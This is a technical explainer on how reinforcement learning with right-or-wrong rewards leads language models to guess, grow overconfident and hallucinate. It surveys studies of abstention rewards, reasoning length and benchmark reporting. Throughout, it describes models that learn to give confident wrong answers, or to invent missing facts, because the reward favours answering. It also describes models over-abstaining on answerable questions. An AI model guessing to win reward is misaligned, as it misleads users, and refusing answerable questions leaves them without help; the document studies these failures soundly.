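Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to a question, of which one is right, five are wrong and two are abstentions. The mean reward is 1/8 = 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) = 0.331. The right answer's advantage, which is its reward relative to the group, is (1 − 0.125)/0.331 = +2.65. The wrong answers and the abstentions each get (0 − 0.125)/0.331 = −0.38.

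The two abstentions therefore get the same penalty as the five errors. Added together, the six attempts to answer have an advantage of about +0.76, and the two abstentions have −0.76, so the update as a whole favours answering. (The sum is only a guide to how behaviour will change, because a network can't adjust each kind of response separately.)

This update is what the developer wants if the model knew the right answer. But it also makes a lucky guess more probable and abstentions less probable. The lucky answer is useless for other questions, but a greater readiness to answer can carry over to all of them. This is a plausible account of how guessing spreads, though we can't prove it from the arithmetic of one step.

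The table gives the advantages for other groups of eight.

| Right answers in the group | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each error or abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When no response in a group is right, every reward equals the group's mean and the group has no effect on the model. Training on that group therefore neither discourages invented answers nor encourages abstention. If each guess at a birthday has a 1/365 chance of being right, only about 2% of groups of eight contain a right answer, compared with 34% if each guess has a 5% chance. The pressure against abstaining therefore comes mostly from questions the model can sometimes get right, rather than from hopeless ones.

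*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) scores errors at −1 instead of 0. If abstentions also count as incorrect, this makes no difference to these numbers, because GRPO's normalisation cancels the change of scale. The incentive changes only if an abstention scores higher than an error.

PPO subtracts a learned prediction of the reward instead of the group's mean, so a question that the model never gets right can still affect training if the prediction was too high. But errors and abstentions still get the same reward.

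### Why confidence rises as well

A model that always guesses could in principle remain calibrated, if its token probabilities matched its chances of being right. The binary reward works against this too. Suppose that on a set of similar questions the model's favourite answer is right 70% of the time and its second choice is right the other 30%. If it gives the favourite with probability *q* and the second choice with probability 1 − *q*, its expected reward is

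$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

At the calibrated value, *q* = 0.7, the expected reward is 0.58, and it rises linearly to 0.70 at *q* = 1. A model that fully maximises the binary reward therefore gives its most likely answer with 100% token confidence, even though that answer is wrong 30% of the time. Cross-entropy loss on the same questions would be lowest at *q* = 0.7.

Ma and colleagues analyse a single question with known correct outputs. The expected reward is the total probability of those outputs, so a model can earn the maximum by putting all its probability on one correct output or by dividing it among several. Ma and colleagues therefore go too far in claiming that every optimum puts all the probability on one output unless the training objective also rewards a wider spread. In practice, according to *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), training for expected reward can leave much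 of a model's probability on single outputs.

The model is right to be nearly certain about questions it has learned to answer, but that certainty can carry over to questions it gets wrong. Ma and colleagues explain that a model's probabilities vary smoothly with its input, so it tends to be similarly confident on two similar problems, even if it gets one right and the other wrong. For example, changing one number in a mathematics problem changes the right answer but may barely affect the model's confidence.

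They tested the effect by training Qwen3-8B, with its extended reasoning mode off, using GRPO on DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They then measured confidence on AIME24, a set of problems from a 2024 American competition, which they sampled eight times. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so its confidence differed little from one answer to the next. Positive calibration error, which counts only overconfidence, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. That is about half as much as confidence rose, probably because accuracy also improved.

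This result comes from one model on one small test, and it covers only token confidence, which Ma and colleagues define as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. For a 500-token solution, a product of 0.88 would require an average token probability of 0.9997, so the published values may cover a shorter stretch of text or be adjusted for length. The direction of the change is therefore more informative than the level. Stated confidence and agreement between samples could have changed differently.

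The Tülu 3 measurements by Huang and colleagues point the same way on factual questions, although RLVR raised the share of confident answers that were wrong by less than demonstrations or DPO did. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) goes further and calls models trained with RLVR "systematically overconfident", citing several studies. It also points to a practical cost, which is that software often uses confidence to decide which answers need checking, and a confident error passes straight through. A developer can watch for this by tracking average confidence on wrong answers during the run. (Ma and colleagues' remedy, DCPO, gives a stated confidence its own reward.)

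### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether this kind of training makes models answer questions that have no answer. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to edit problems from DeepScaleR so that they looked solvable but weren't. o3-mini could delete a key fact, make one ambiguous, add an unrealistic condition, change the question to one about something the problem never mentioned, or remove the question. It could also leave a problem alone if no edit would be plausible.

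One of the original problems describes consecutive positive integers, starting with 1, on a blackboard. Someone erases one, and the rest average 35 7/17. The edited version omits that the numbers start with 1, so many different sets fit the description. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Two of the researchers checked a sample of the edits and judged 86.93% of o3-mini's to be correct. The rest, about one in eight, were faulty, for instance because the problem was still solvable. Even after discussion, the reviewers agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.519, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), which suggests that it can be hard to tell whether a competition problem has an answer.

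Shi and colleagues used PPO to train four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, two of them base models and two instruction-tuned. Every question ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. After training on the original problems alone, all four models abstained less on three sets of unanswerable questions. On UMWP, a set of math word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 30% to 8%.

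They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. Abstaining on these earned a reward of 1, and any answer earned 0. The remaining problems kept the binary correctness reward. The table compares the models after ordinary training and after training with the 10% mix. SelfAware consists of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, while MATH-500 and AMC23 consist of solvable math problems.

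| Model | Abstained on UMWP | Abstained on SelfAware | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Accuracy on AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |

The mix worked well for the three larger models and poorly for the smallest, which needed 30% unanswerable problems before it abstained reliably. Accuracy fell most on AMC23, but that test has only 40 questions, so a drop of 8 points is about three questions. Larger shares of unanswerable problems reduced accuracy more clearly. With half the problems unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems was about 45%, compared with 55% after ordinary training.

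These results are good evidence that ordinary training teaches models to answer even when they should abstain, and that a fairly small change in the data can reverse this. Abstaining is never right in the original training set, because every problem has an answer. The 10% mix adds problems where abstaining is the right response.

But the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim by Shi and colleagues that the models learned the limits of their own knowledge. Recognising that a problem lacks information is a different skill from recognising that one doesn't know a fact. Their tests of solvable questions were all mathematical, so a model that abstained on 99% of the unanswerable factual questions might also abstain on many factual questions it could answer. A developer who tries the mix should test the model on answerable factual questions too. Training on the mix also still favours guessing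 on every solvable problem, because abstaining on a hard one gets no reward.

### False statements on the way to a right answer

RLVR can also teach a model falsehoods when its final answer is correct. GRPO applies a response's advantage to all of its tokens, including the reasoning before the answer, so rewarding a correct answer also makes any false statement in that reasoning more probable.

In mathematics, trying an idea and rejecting it can help a model find the solution. Recalling a fact involves no such search, but models trained to reason at length still propose answers and reject them. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives the example of a response that places Mount Everest in Arizona, takes this back and then gives the correct answer. In the models that Atmakuru and Goyal tested, between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the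 reasoning contained a false statement.

They trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families with GRPO on two sets of questions, TriviaQA and QuALITY. QuALITY asks about particular stories and articles, so for this set they first trained each base model on the texts and on demonstrations. During the runs, they collected false statements from responses whose final answers were right. They turned each statement into a multiple-choice question that offered it alongside three plausible alternatives. They then compared how often the model chose the false statement before and after the update that reinforced it.

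On average, the models chose these statements 4.83 percentage points more often after the update. The increase was only 0.17 points for false statements the models made about questions kept out of training. The probability of generating the reinforced statements also rose sharply at the update and stayed higher, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on the multiple-choice format. It persisted through a second pass over the training questions.

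Retracting a statement made almost no difference to its score. On TriviaQA, the scores for retracted and unretracted statements differed by at most 0.18 points in any model. The effect was strongest on hard questions, and Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that GRPO's normalisation is the reason. In a group of eight (see the table), a lone right response has an advantage of +2.65, seven times the +0.38 that each right response gets when seven are right, and any false statements in the lone response get the same extra weight.

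Another test replaced one of the alternatives with "None of the above", which was then the correct choice. Averaged over all the models and both sets of questions, the models chose it 29.5% of the time before the update and 22.3% afterwards. Here the model abstains less because it has become more familiar with a particular false claim, which is a different cause from the one in the eight-sample example.

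The size of the harm in ordinary use is uncertain. Choosing a false statement from a list doesn't mean the model would volunteer it, as Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge. The comparison with untrained questions also doesn't show how much of the effect comes from rewarding the response and how much from training on the question at all. A comparison with false statements from responses that training made less probable would better separate the two.

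Accuracy on new questions improved over two passes, by an average of 8.9% on QuALITY and 3.2% on TriviaQA, so a developer who watched only accuracy would miss the problem. A standard safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the starting model, lowered the average effect on QuALITY by only 0.52 points, from 5.66, when given a weight of 0.001. A heavier penalty might do more, but it would also slow the learning the developer wants.

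Checking each statement in the reasoning would address the cause more directly, but it takes a lot of work for long responses, and penalising every false statement might discourage the trial and error that helps with mathematics. An easier option, suggested by the results on hard questions but not yet tested, is to leave out factual questions that the model almost never gets right.

### When training on verified outcomes leaves a model calibrated

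Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained well-calibrated models with reinforcement learning on verified outcomes. The model stated the probability of an event. The reward, a proper scoring rule, was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome. A prediction of 0.8 earned ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event occurred and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it didn't.

They ran a simulation with known probabilities and then trained Qwen3-4B on the results of a real laboratory experiment. The model had to predict whether disrupting one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in other genes. Besides GRPO and PPO, they tested RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group, and a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of the stated probabilities.

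| Algorithm | Simulation | Gene experiment |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

All four had almost the same accuracy in the gene experiment, 67% or 68%. In the simulation, ordinary GRPO pushed every prediction to the highest available value, 0.99, if the true probability was above a half, and to the lowest, 0.01, if it was below.

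The division by the standard deviation causes this. Suppose the true probability is 0.8 and the model's predictions cluster around 0.8. Raising a prediction by 0.01 gains about 0.0125 in reward when the event happens and loses about 0.05 when it doesn't. Without the division, the expected gain (0.8 × 0.0125) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 0.05), so the predictions don't move. But GRPO scores all the predictions in a group against the same outcome. Their rewards are about four times as spread out when the event doesn't happen as when it does, so the division shrinks the loss to the size of the gain. An 80% chance of a gain then outweighs a 20% chance of an equal loss, and the predictions rise. The same imbalance remains at 0.9 and 0.95, so they keep rising.

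*AlphaBet* (2026), a method for training models to forecast events, leaves out the division for this reason. Its analysis shows that besides causing overconfidence, the division can flatten the predicted probabilities or shift them from one outcome to another when an event has several possible outcomes.

Dropping the division is an easy change when the reward is a proper scoring rule, but it doesn't fix a binary correctness reward. In the eight-sample group without the division, the right answer has an advantage of +0.875, while errors and abstentions still have the same advantage, −0.125 each. Bereket and Leskovec's models were calibrated because an accurate probability earned the highest reward. They also tested the models only on the kind of prediction they had trained them to make, so it's unclear whether the calibration would carry over to other questions.

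## Judging reports that reasoning models hallucinate more

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before its final answer, and developers usually train it to do so with reinforcement learning. If right-or-wrong rewards train models to guess, reasoning models should hallucinate more than others. OpenAI published figures in April 2025 that seemed to confirm this, but the company compared reasoning models only with each other.

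### OpenAI's figures for o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI (2025) gave the figures in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, a document that describes the new models and their safety tests. OpenAI had tested the models on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, and compared them with o1, an earlier reasoning model. Five days after the card came out, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) noted that its section on hallucinations was getting a lot of attention.

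| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA: accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA: hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA: accuracy | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA: hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |

On PersonQA, o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1, and o4-mini three times as often. OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less. It attributed o3's result to its tendency to "make more claims overall", which produces more true claims as well as more false ones, but said the cause needed more research.

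The figures fit this explanation if both rates are shares of all questions. The card doesn't state the denominator, and it describes both tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers. But shares of attempted answers would add up to 100%, and o1's accuracy and hallucination rates on PersonQA add up to only 63%. The other 37% are probably abstentions, compared with 8% for o3.

On this reading, o3 attempted 29 more questions in every 100 than o1 did, and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. If o3 did as well as o1 on the questions that o1 attempted, it got 41% of the extra ones right, compared with 75% of o1's attempts. A user would be better off with o1 if a wrong answer does more than about 0.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

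The table gives wrong answers on PersonQA with each of the three possible denominators, again assuming that the remainder are abstentions.

| Denominator | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Questions attempted | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 30% | 80% | 75% |

With the last denominator, o3 has both the highest accuracy and the highest hallucination rate. For every 100 questions, it failed to answer 41 correctly, getting 33 wrong and abstaining on 8. Accuracy depends mostly on how much a model knows, while this rate depends on how it responds when it doesn't know, so a model can have a higher hallucination rate than one that knows far less.

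The card can't show that reasoning caused the increase, because o1 is a reasoning model too. OpenAI trained all its o-series models with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. The card's short description of the training doesn't list what changed between o1 and o3.

### Newer models have lower rates

The o3 figures are a year and a half old, and OpenAI's later models have done better. GPT-5-mini, for example, abstained on most SimpleQA questions, whereas o4-mini almost never did. In September 2026, The Next Web (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 4.2% in OpenAI's tests, down from 12.2%, apparently for GPT-5.6 Sol.

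The Next Web gives the two percentages without naming a test or a denominator, so comparing the 4.2% with o3's 33% doesn't show that hallucination has fallen by seven-eighths. o3's own rate was 33% on one test and 51% on the other, and on PersonQA it would be 80% with a different denominator. Still, the newer figures suggest that the rise from o1 to o3 was not the start of a lasting trend.

### Does training a model to reason make it hallucinate more?

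The best test would start from one base model and change only the training. Studies that come close to this design disagree. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes two. Yao and colleagues (2025) found that demonstration training followed by RLVR can reduce hallucination, while either one alone tends to increase it. Li and Ng (2025) found that reinforcement learning often increases hallucination even after demonstration training.

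Each stage alone could plausibly do harm, since demonstrations may contain facts the model doesn't know and a binary correctness reward never favours abstaining. It is harder to explain why the two together would do less harm. Hu and colleagues cite other studies in which reinforcement learning partly reversed the losses that demonstrations had caused on unfamiliar tasks, and something similar might happen with facts. But Tülu 3 had both stages, and its confident errors still became more common throughout training. That count leaves out errors with low token confidence, so we can't tell from it whether hallucination as a whole increased.

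The evidence on abstention is more consistent. AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al., 2025) combines 20 datasets in which a model should decline to answer some questions, for reasons such as missing context, a false premise, outdated information or an answer that nobody knows. According to *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), AbstentionBench's main finding on reasoning is that training models to reason makes them worse at abstaining.

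Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, made a similar comparison with six pairs of models, each pairing a reasoning model with an ordinary instruction-tuned counterpart. They drew their questions from AbstentionBench and QuestBench, which removes one necessary fact from grade-school mathematics problems. In the prompt, they warned the models that information might be missing.

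Even with this warning, the reasoning models were worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at answering the others correctly. The instruction-tuned models were better at abstaining, mainly because of four of the six pairs. Reasoning training is meant to improve answers to answerable questions, which could explain part of this contrast. The developers may also have changed other parts of the training between the two models in a pair. But the result agrees with the hallucination-tax experiment, in which ordinary RLVR reduced abstention.

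### Questions about things that don't exist

Jung and Gonen tested abstention on facts rather than on problems with missing information. They made more than 60,000 names of things that don't exist by recombining parts of real names, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry", for example. They discarded any name that appeared in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text. They asked models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated. They counted a response as a hallucination unless another model judged it to be an abstention.

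The table shows selected models' published scores on two samples of the names, averaged over the four kinds of question.

| Model | Invented terms | Invented events, works and places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 47% | 51% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 29% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 45% | 49% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 10% | 27% |
| Llama 3 70B | 22% | 21% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69% | 74% |

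The first three rows are the ones that Jung and Gonen class as reasoning models. They hallucinated more than most of the others, but Gemma 3 12B was worse than any of them. Differences between model families are clearly large, and none of the reasoning models has a counterpart here with the same base model. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the effect of reasoning training. (DeepSeek made its model by training Qwen on reasoning written by the larger R1, without further reinforcement learning. Its high rate is what Yao and colleagues' finding would predict, but it is only one model.)

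The hallucination rate depended heavily on the question. GPT-OSS hallucinated less than 5% of the time when Jung and Gonen asked whether an invented thing existed, but between 44% and 80% of the time when they asked where it came from or took place. The model could usually recognise an invented name, but often failed to do so when the wording of the question implied that the thing was real. A test made up only of questions about existence would miss most of these hallucinations.

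### Does reasoning for longer make a model hallucinate more?

A developer can change how long a model reasons without retraining it, and most of the evidence suggests that longer reasoning doesn't increase hallucination. In the table above, GPT-OSS hallucinated less with medium reasoning than with low.

That improvement may be smaller than it looks, because Jung and Gonen scored reasoning models only on responses that reached a final answer. At the medium and high levels, GPT-OSS often ran out of tokens before reaching one. If a fifth of its medium-level responses about invented terms were unfinished, and all of those would have ended in a hallucination, its hallucination rate at that level would be 43% instead of 29%, close to the 47% at the low level.

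Jung and Gonen suggest that longer reasoning may help by improving a model's recall of what it knows. They cite *Thinking to Recall*, a 2026 paper by Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, which describes two ways this could work. The extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers, and writing out one fact can lead it to a related one. Better recall more easily explains improved answers about real things than abstention when asked about invented ones.

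*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that fit this account. Its test, TrapQA, includes 2,925 questions that describe a scientist and ask which of two similar people fits. One detail rules out one of them. In a simple example from the paper, a physicist who did not formulate special relativity could be Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. The researchers also asked two questions about the deciding facts, to check whether the model knew them. They switched off web search and ran each model with little reasoning and with more, using the chat and reasoning modes for DeepSeek.

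| Model | Wrong scientist: less → more reasoning | Both facts right when asked separately: less → more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% → 6.2% | 76% → 86% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% → 10.6% | 60% → 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% → 10.3% | 86% → 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% → 3.1% | 97% → 98% |

All four models recalled at least slightly more facts with more reasoning. Claude also became better at using the facts it knew. On questions where it had both facts right, its error rate fell from 19.0% to 2.6%. Gemini made 19 more errors with more reasoning, which could be due to chance. Gemini also helped to write the questions, which may have lowered its error rate. A larger limitation is that the models had to choose one of the two scientists, so the test measures whether reasoning improves answers but not whether it makes a model more likely to abstain.

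*HalluWorld*, by Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), covers both. It tests models with questions about three artificial worlds: a grid of rooms and objects, a chess game, and a record of commands and output from a computer terminal. A program stores the complete state of each world and uses it to mark answers automatically. The paper counts any answer that is false in its world as a hallucination. This is broader than the usual meaning, since it includes miscounting the balls in a room.

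The table shows hallucination rates for two models at different reasoning budgets, meaning how much they may reason before answering.

| Reasoning budget | Grid: GPT-5.5 | Grid: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Terminal: GPT-5.5 | Terminal: Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 7.2% | 13.6% | 20.8% |
| Low | 5.0% | 8.1% | 5.1% | 19.7% |
| Medium | 5.0% | 7.7% | 5.9% | 17.8% |
| High | 4.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
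| Highest | – | 8.1% | 4.7% | 13.8% |

The reasoning budget made almost no difference to GPT-5.5's hallucination rate on the grid. In the terminal tasks, even a low budget removed more than half of its errors. In chess, its hallucination rate fell from 48.3% without reasoning to 0.3% with a medium budget. The claim that reasoning doesn't affect GPT-5.5's hallucination rate is therefore true in only one of the three worlds.

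Some of the benefit may come from the limits on output. Liu and colleagues generally allowed 256 tokens for an answer and about 16,000 more for reasoning. Without the reasoning allowance, a model had little room to work out a chess position. They note that these limits also make it unfair to compare reasoning models with others on the terminal tasks.

Reasoning increased errors in one category, grid questions about causes and consequences, such as which tiles a flood will have covered a few steps later. Sonnet's error rate on these questions rose from 19.7% without reasoning to 27.1% with the highest reasoning budget. Liu and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of thought gives the model more opportunities to invent intermediate states, but they didn't test this explanation.

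The terminal tasks also include about a hundred questions that test whether a model recognises the limits of the evidence. GPT-5.5 answered 81% of these correctly without reasoning, 78% with a low budget, 77% with a medium one, 84% with a high one and 79% with the highest. These differences amount to a few questions each, so they don't show a clear effect. But with the same reasoning budgets, its accuracy on every other kind of terminal question rose to at least 97%. More reasoning helped the model find answers in the record much more than it helped it recognise when an answer was missing.

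### Rewarding models for stopping early

Tsvilodub and colleagues studied how reasoning models handle questions that lack necessary information. By their count, the models mentioned the gap within about the first quarter of the chain of thought, then kept reasoning. Some filled the gap with an estimate, such as a typical number of students on a campus, and calculated an answer from it. Across four models, the chain of thought averaged 1,261 tokens for unanswerable questions and 1,055 for answerable ones. In a separate study, 83 participants spent about the same time on both kinds.

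The researchers therefore designed a GRPO reward, called SURE, that penalises the part of the reasoning after the gap has come up:

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,a - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

Here $a$ is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and $k$ is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. If a model first mentions the gap in sentence 10 of 40 and then abstains, its reward is 0.625. If it abstains after 12 sentences instead, the reward is 0.917. If it guesses after 40 sentences, the reward is 0.125. A model could also avoid the penalty by mentioning the gap later, but this didn't happen. The first mention stayed in about the same place in the three 4-billion-parameter models and moved earlier in the 8-billion-parameter model.

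The study compared SURE with a reward for correctness alone and with one that also penalised every token beyond a minimum length. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and all three rewards gave credit for abstaining on them.

| Reward | Average reasoning on unanswerable questions | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 1,261 tokens | – |
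| Correctness only | 1,170 tokens | −2 points |
| Correctness and length penalty | 243 tokens | −9 points |
| SURE | 591 tokens | −3 points |

With SURE, the share of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained rose by 17.5 percentage points on average (the paper's abstract gives the gain as 14.7%). Reasoning became about 44% shorter across answerable and unanswerable questions, and accuracy fell slightly. The simple length penalty saved more computation but reduced accuracy more.

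The experiment doesn't show that long reasoning kept the models from abstaining. The correctness-only reward hardly shortened the reasoning, yet it also improved abstention. All three rewards gave credit for a correct abstention, which may account for much of the gain. The test questions also came from the same two benchmarks as the training questions, and every prompt mentioned that information might be missing. A developer should check whether the improvement remains without that hint.

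### A checklist for reading these reports

Seven details determine how much a report can show. The table applies them to the o3 system card and to PhantomBench.

| What to check | o3 system card | PhantomBench |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model | Unstated | Only for the two GPT-OSS settings |
| Share of questions attempted | Unstated; probably 63% for o1 and 92% for o3 on PersonQA | The same as the hallucination rate, since every attempt counts as false |
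| Denominator | Unstated; probably all questions | All responses, but only finished ones for reasoning models |
| Claims per answer | No count, although OpenAI's explanation depends on it | No count |
| Search access | Unstated for these tests | No search described |
| Reasoning budget | Unstated | Low and medium for GPT-OSS |
| Training or longer reasoning | Two reasoning models with different training | Longer reasoning for GPT-OSS; different models otherwise |

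The o3 card is evidence that o3 answered more PersonQA questions than o1 and made more errors, but it does not establish why. PhantomBench gives useful evidence about reasoning length in one model. Its comparison of reasoning models with other models controls for too few differences between them to show the effect of training.

The number of claims matters most for long answers. If each claim independently has a 10% chance of being false, an answer with 10 claims has a 65% chance of containing at least one false claim, and an answer with 20 claims has an 88% chance. A model that writes more would look worse on a test that marks whole answers, even if its individual claims were just as reliable. Abstentions can contain false claims too. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found that 23 made specific claims about related things, and 11 of those 23 included an error.

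Search can make the same model look much better. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots with web search often abstained on invented names, probably because the search found nothing. Readers would therefore learn little about how either model was trained by comparing a chatbot that can search with a model that can't.

It also helps to check how often the model abstains on questions it should answer. On PhantomBench, the models that did best on invented names tended to abstain more on common real names.

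A model may hallucinate more after reasoning training because of the training itself or because it now reasons for longer. A developer can separate these causes by testing the copies saved before and after RLVR on the same mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, giving each copy a short and then a long reasoning budget. If the later copy hallucinates more at both budgets, the training is the likely cause. If hallucination rises only when the budget increases, the developer can fix it by limiting how long the model reasons.

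## Setting a reward for "I don't know"

A developer can counter the binary reward's incentive to guess by scoring a wrong answer lower than an abstention. The usual scheme gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, where the developer chooses the penalty λ.

### The abstention threshold

If a model has a probability *p* of answering correctly, its expected reward for answering is

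$$p - \lambda(1-p) = (1+\lambda)\,p - \lambda$$

This is above zero, the reward for abstaining, only when *p* is greater than λ/(1+λ), the abstention threshold. Answering only above this threshold is called Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970 for recognition systems that can reject an input.

| Penalty λ | Abstention threshold | Expected reward for answering when *p* is 80% |
|---|---|---|
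| 0 | 0% | +0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | +0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |

A penalty of 3 suits a product in which a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good. Developers can also use such a penalty to score finished models. Some papers instead fix the reward for a wrong answer at −1 and vary the reward for abstaining, *a*. The threshold is then (1 + *a*)/2, so *a* = 0 gives 50% and *a* = 0.3 gives 65%.

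The earlier group of eight responses had one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions. With rewards of +1, −1 and 0, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71. GRPO gives the right answer an advantage of +2.12, each wrong answer −0.71 and each abstention +0.71. The advantages add up to −1.41 for the six attempts and +1.41 for the two abstentions, so the update as a whole favours abstaining, whereas under the binary reward it favoured answering.

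With λ = 1, an abstention has a positive advantage exactly when the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. If four answers were right and two wrong, each abstention would have an advantage of −0.30. Training with the same reward therefore makes the model abstain more on questions it usually gets wrong and less on those it usually gets right.

### TruthRL

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with this reward, using λ = 1. For comparison, they trained the same models with a binary reward that gave −1 for both errors and abstentions. They tested both on four sets of factual questions (CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue), with and without retrieved documents. The table gives averages over the four sets. The abstention rates are calculated as the remainder after correct answers and errors.

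| Model and setting | Right: binary → TruthRL | Wrong: binary → TruthRL | Abstained: binary → TruthRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no documents | 28.6% → 18.6% | 70.6% → 12.9% | 1% → 69% |
| Llama, no documents | 36.7% → 31.0% | 63.3% → 20.5% | 0% → 49% |
| Qwen, with documents | 47.9% → 37.6% | 50.1% → 14.6% | 2% → 48% |
| Llama, with documents | 52.2% → 44.4% | 47.7% → 18.8% | 0% → 37% |

The TruthRL versions of the models gave 6 to 10 fewer right answers per 100 questions and 29 to 58 fewer wrong ones. If TruthRL didn't change which questions a model could answer correctly, the withheld answers would have been right only 12% to 22% of the time. That is well below the 50% threshold, so on average the abstentions were justified.

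Some losses in accuracy are larger than the averages suggest. On MuSiQue without documents, Qwen abstained on 91% of the questions, and its accuracy was 3.6%, compared with 13.2% after binary training. The paper's main measure, a "truthfulness" score, is accuracy minus the hallucination rate. This is the same as the average training reward, so a model trained on that reward should be expected to score well.

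Wei and colleagues also tracked how often the model abstained during training. Under the binary reward, abstention soon fell almost to zero. Under the TruthRL reward, it rose in groups without a right answer and fell in groups with at least one, which suggests the model was learning which questions it could answer and not just abstaining more.

### Changing the size of the reward

A small change in the reward for abstaining can have a large effect, which differs between models. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen 3 4B on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions. Each question had four options plus "I don't know". Right answers always earned +1 and wrong answers −1, while the reward for abstaining varied.

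| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, a random guess among four options earned as much on average as abstaining, and neither model abstained. As the reward rose, Granite went from abstaining on 7% of the questions to 78% in a single step, and at 0.3 it answered none. Qwen changed much more gradually. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance, but Granite's jump is too large for that.

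On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite did not learn to abstain from the same reward. Before training, it abstained on 0.03% of the problems, even when instructed to do so if unsure. At that rate, about one in 400 groups of eight responses would contain an abstention, and GRPO can't reinforce a response that the model doesn't sample.

Jha and colleagues therefore trained Granite first on demonstrations in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version got 35% of problems right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. The version trained with reinforcement learning alone got 66% right and 34% wrong. Adding the demonstrations therefore led to 8 fewer wrong answers per 100 problems, but also 31 fewer right ones. Kang and colleagues' control with randomly placed abstentions suggests that this happened because random labels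 teach a model to abstain but not when to do so.

### Why the right rule can fail in training

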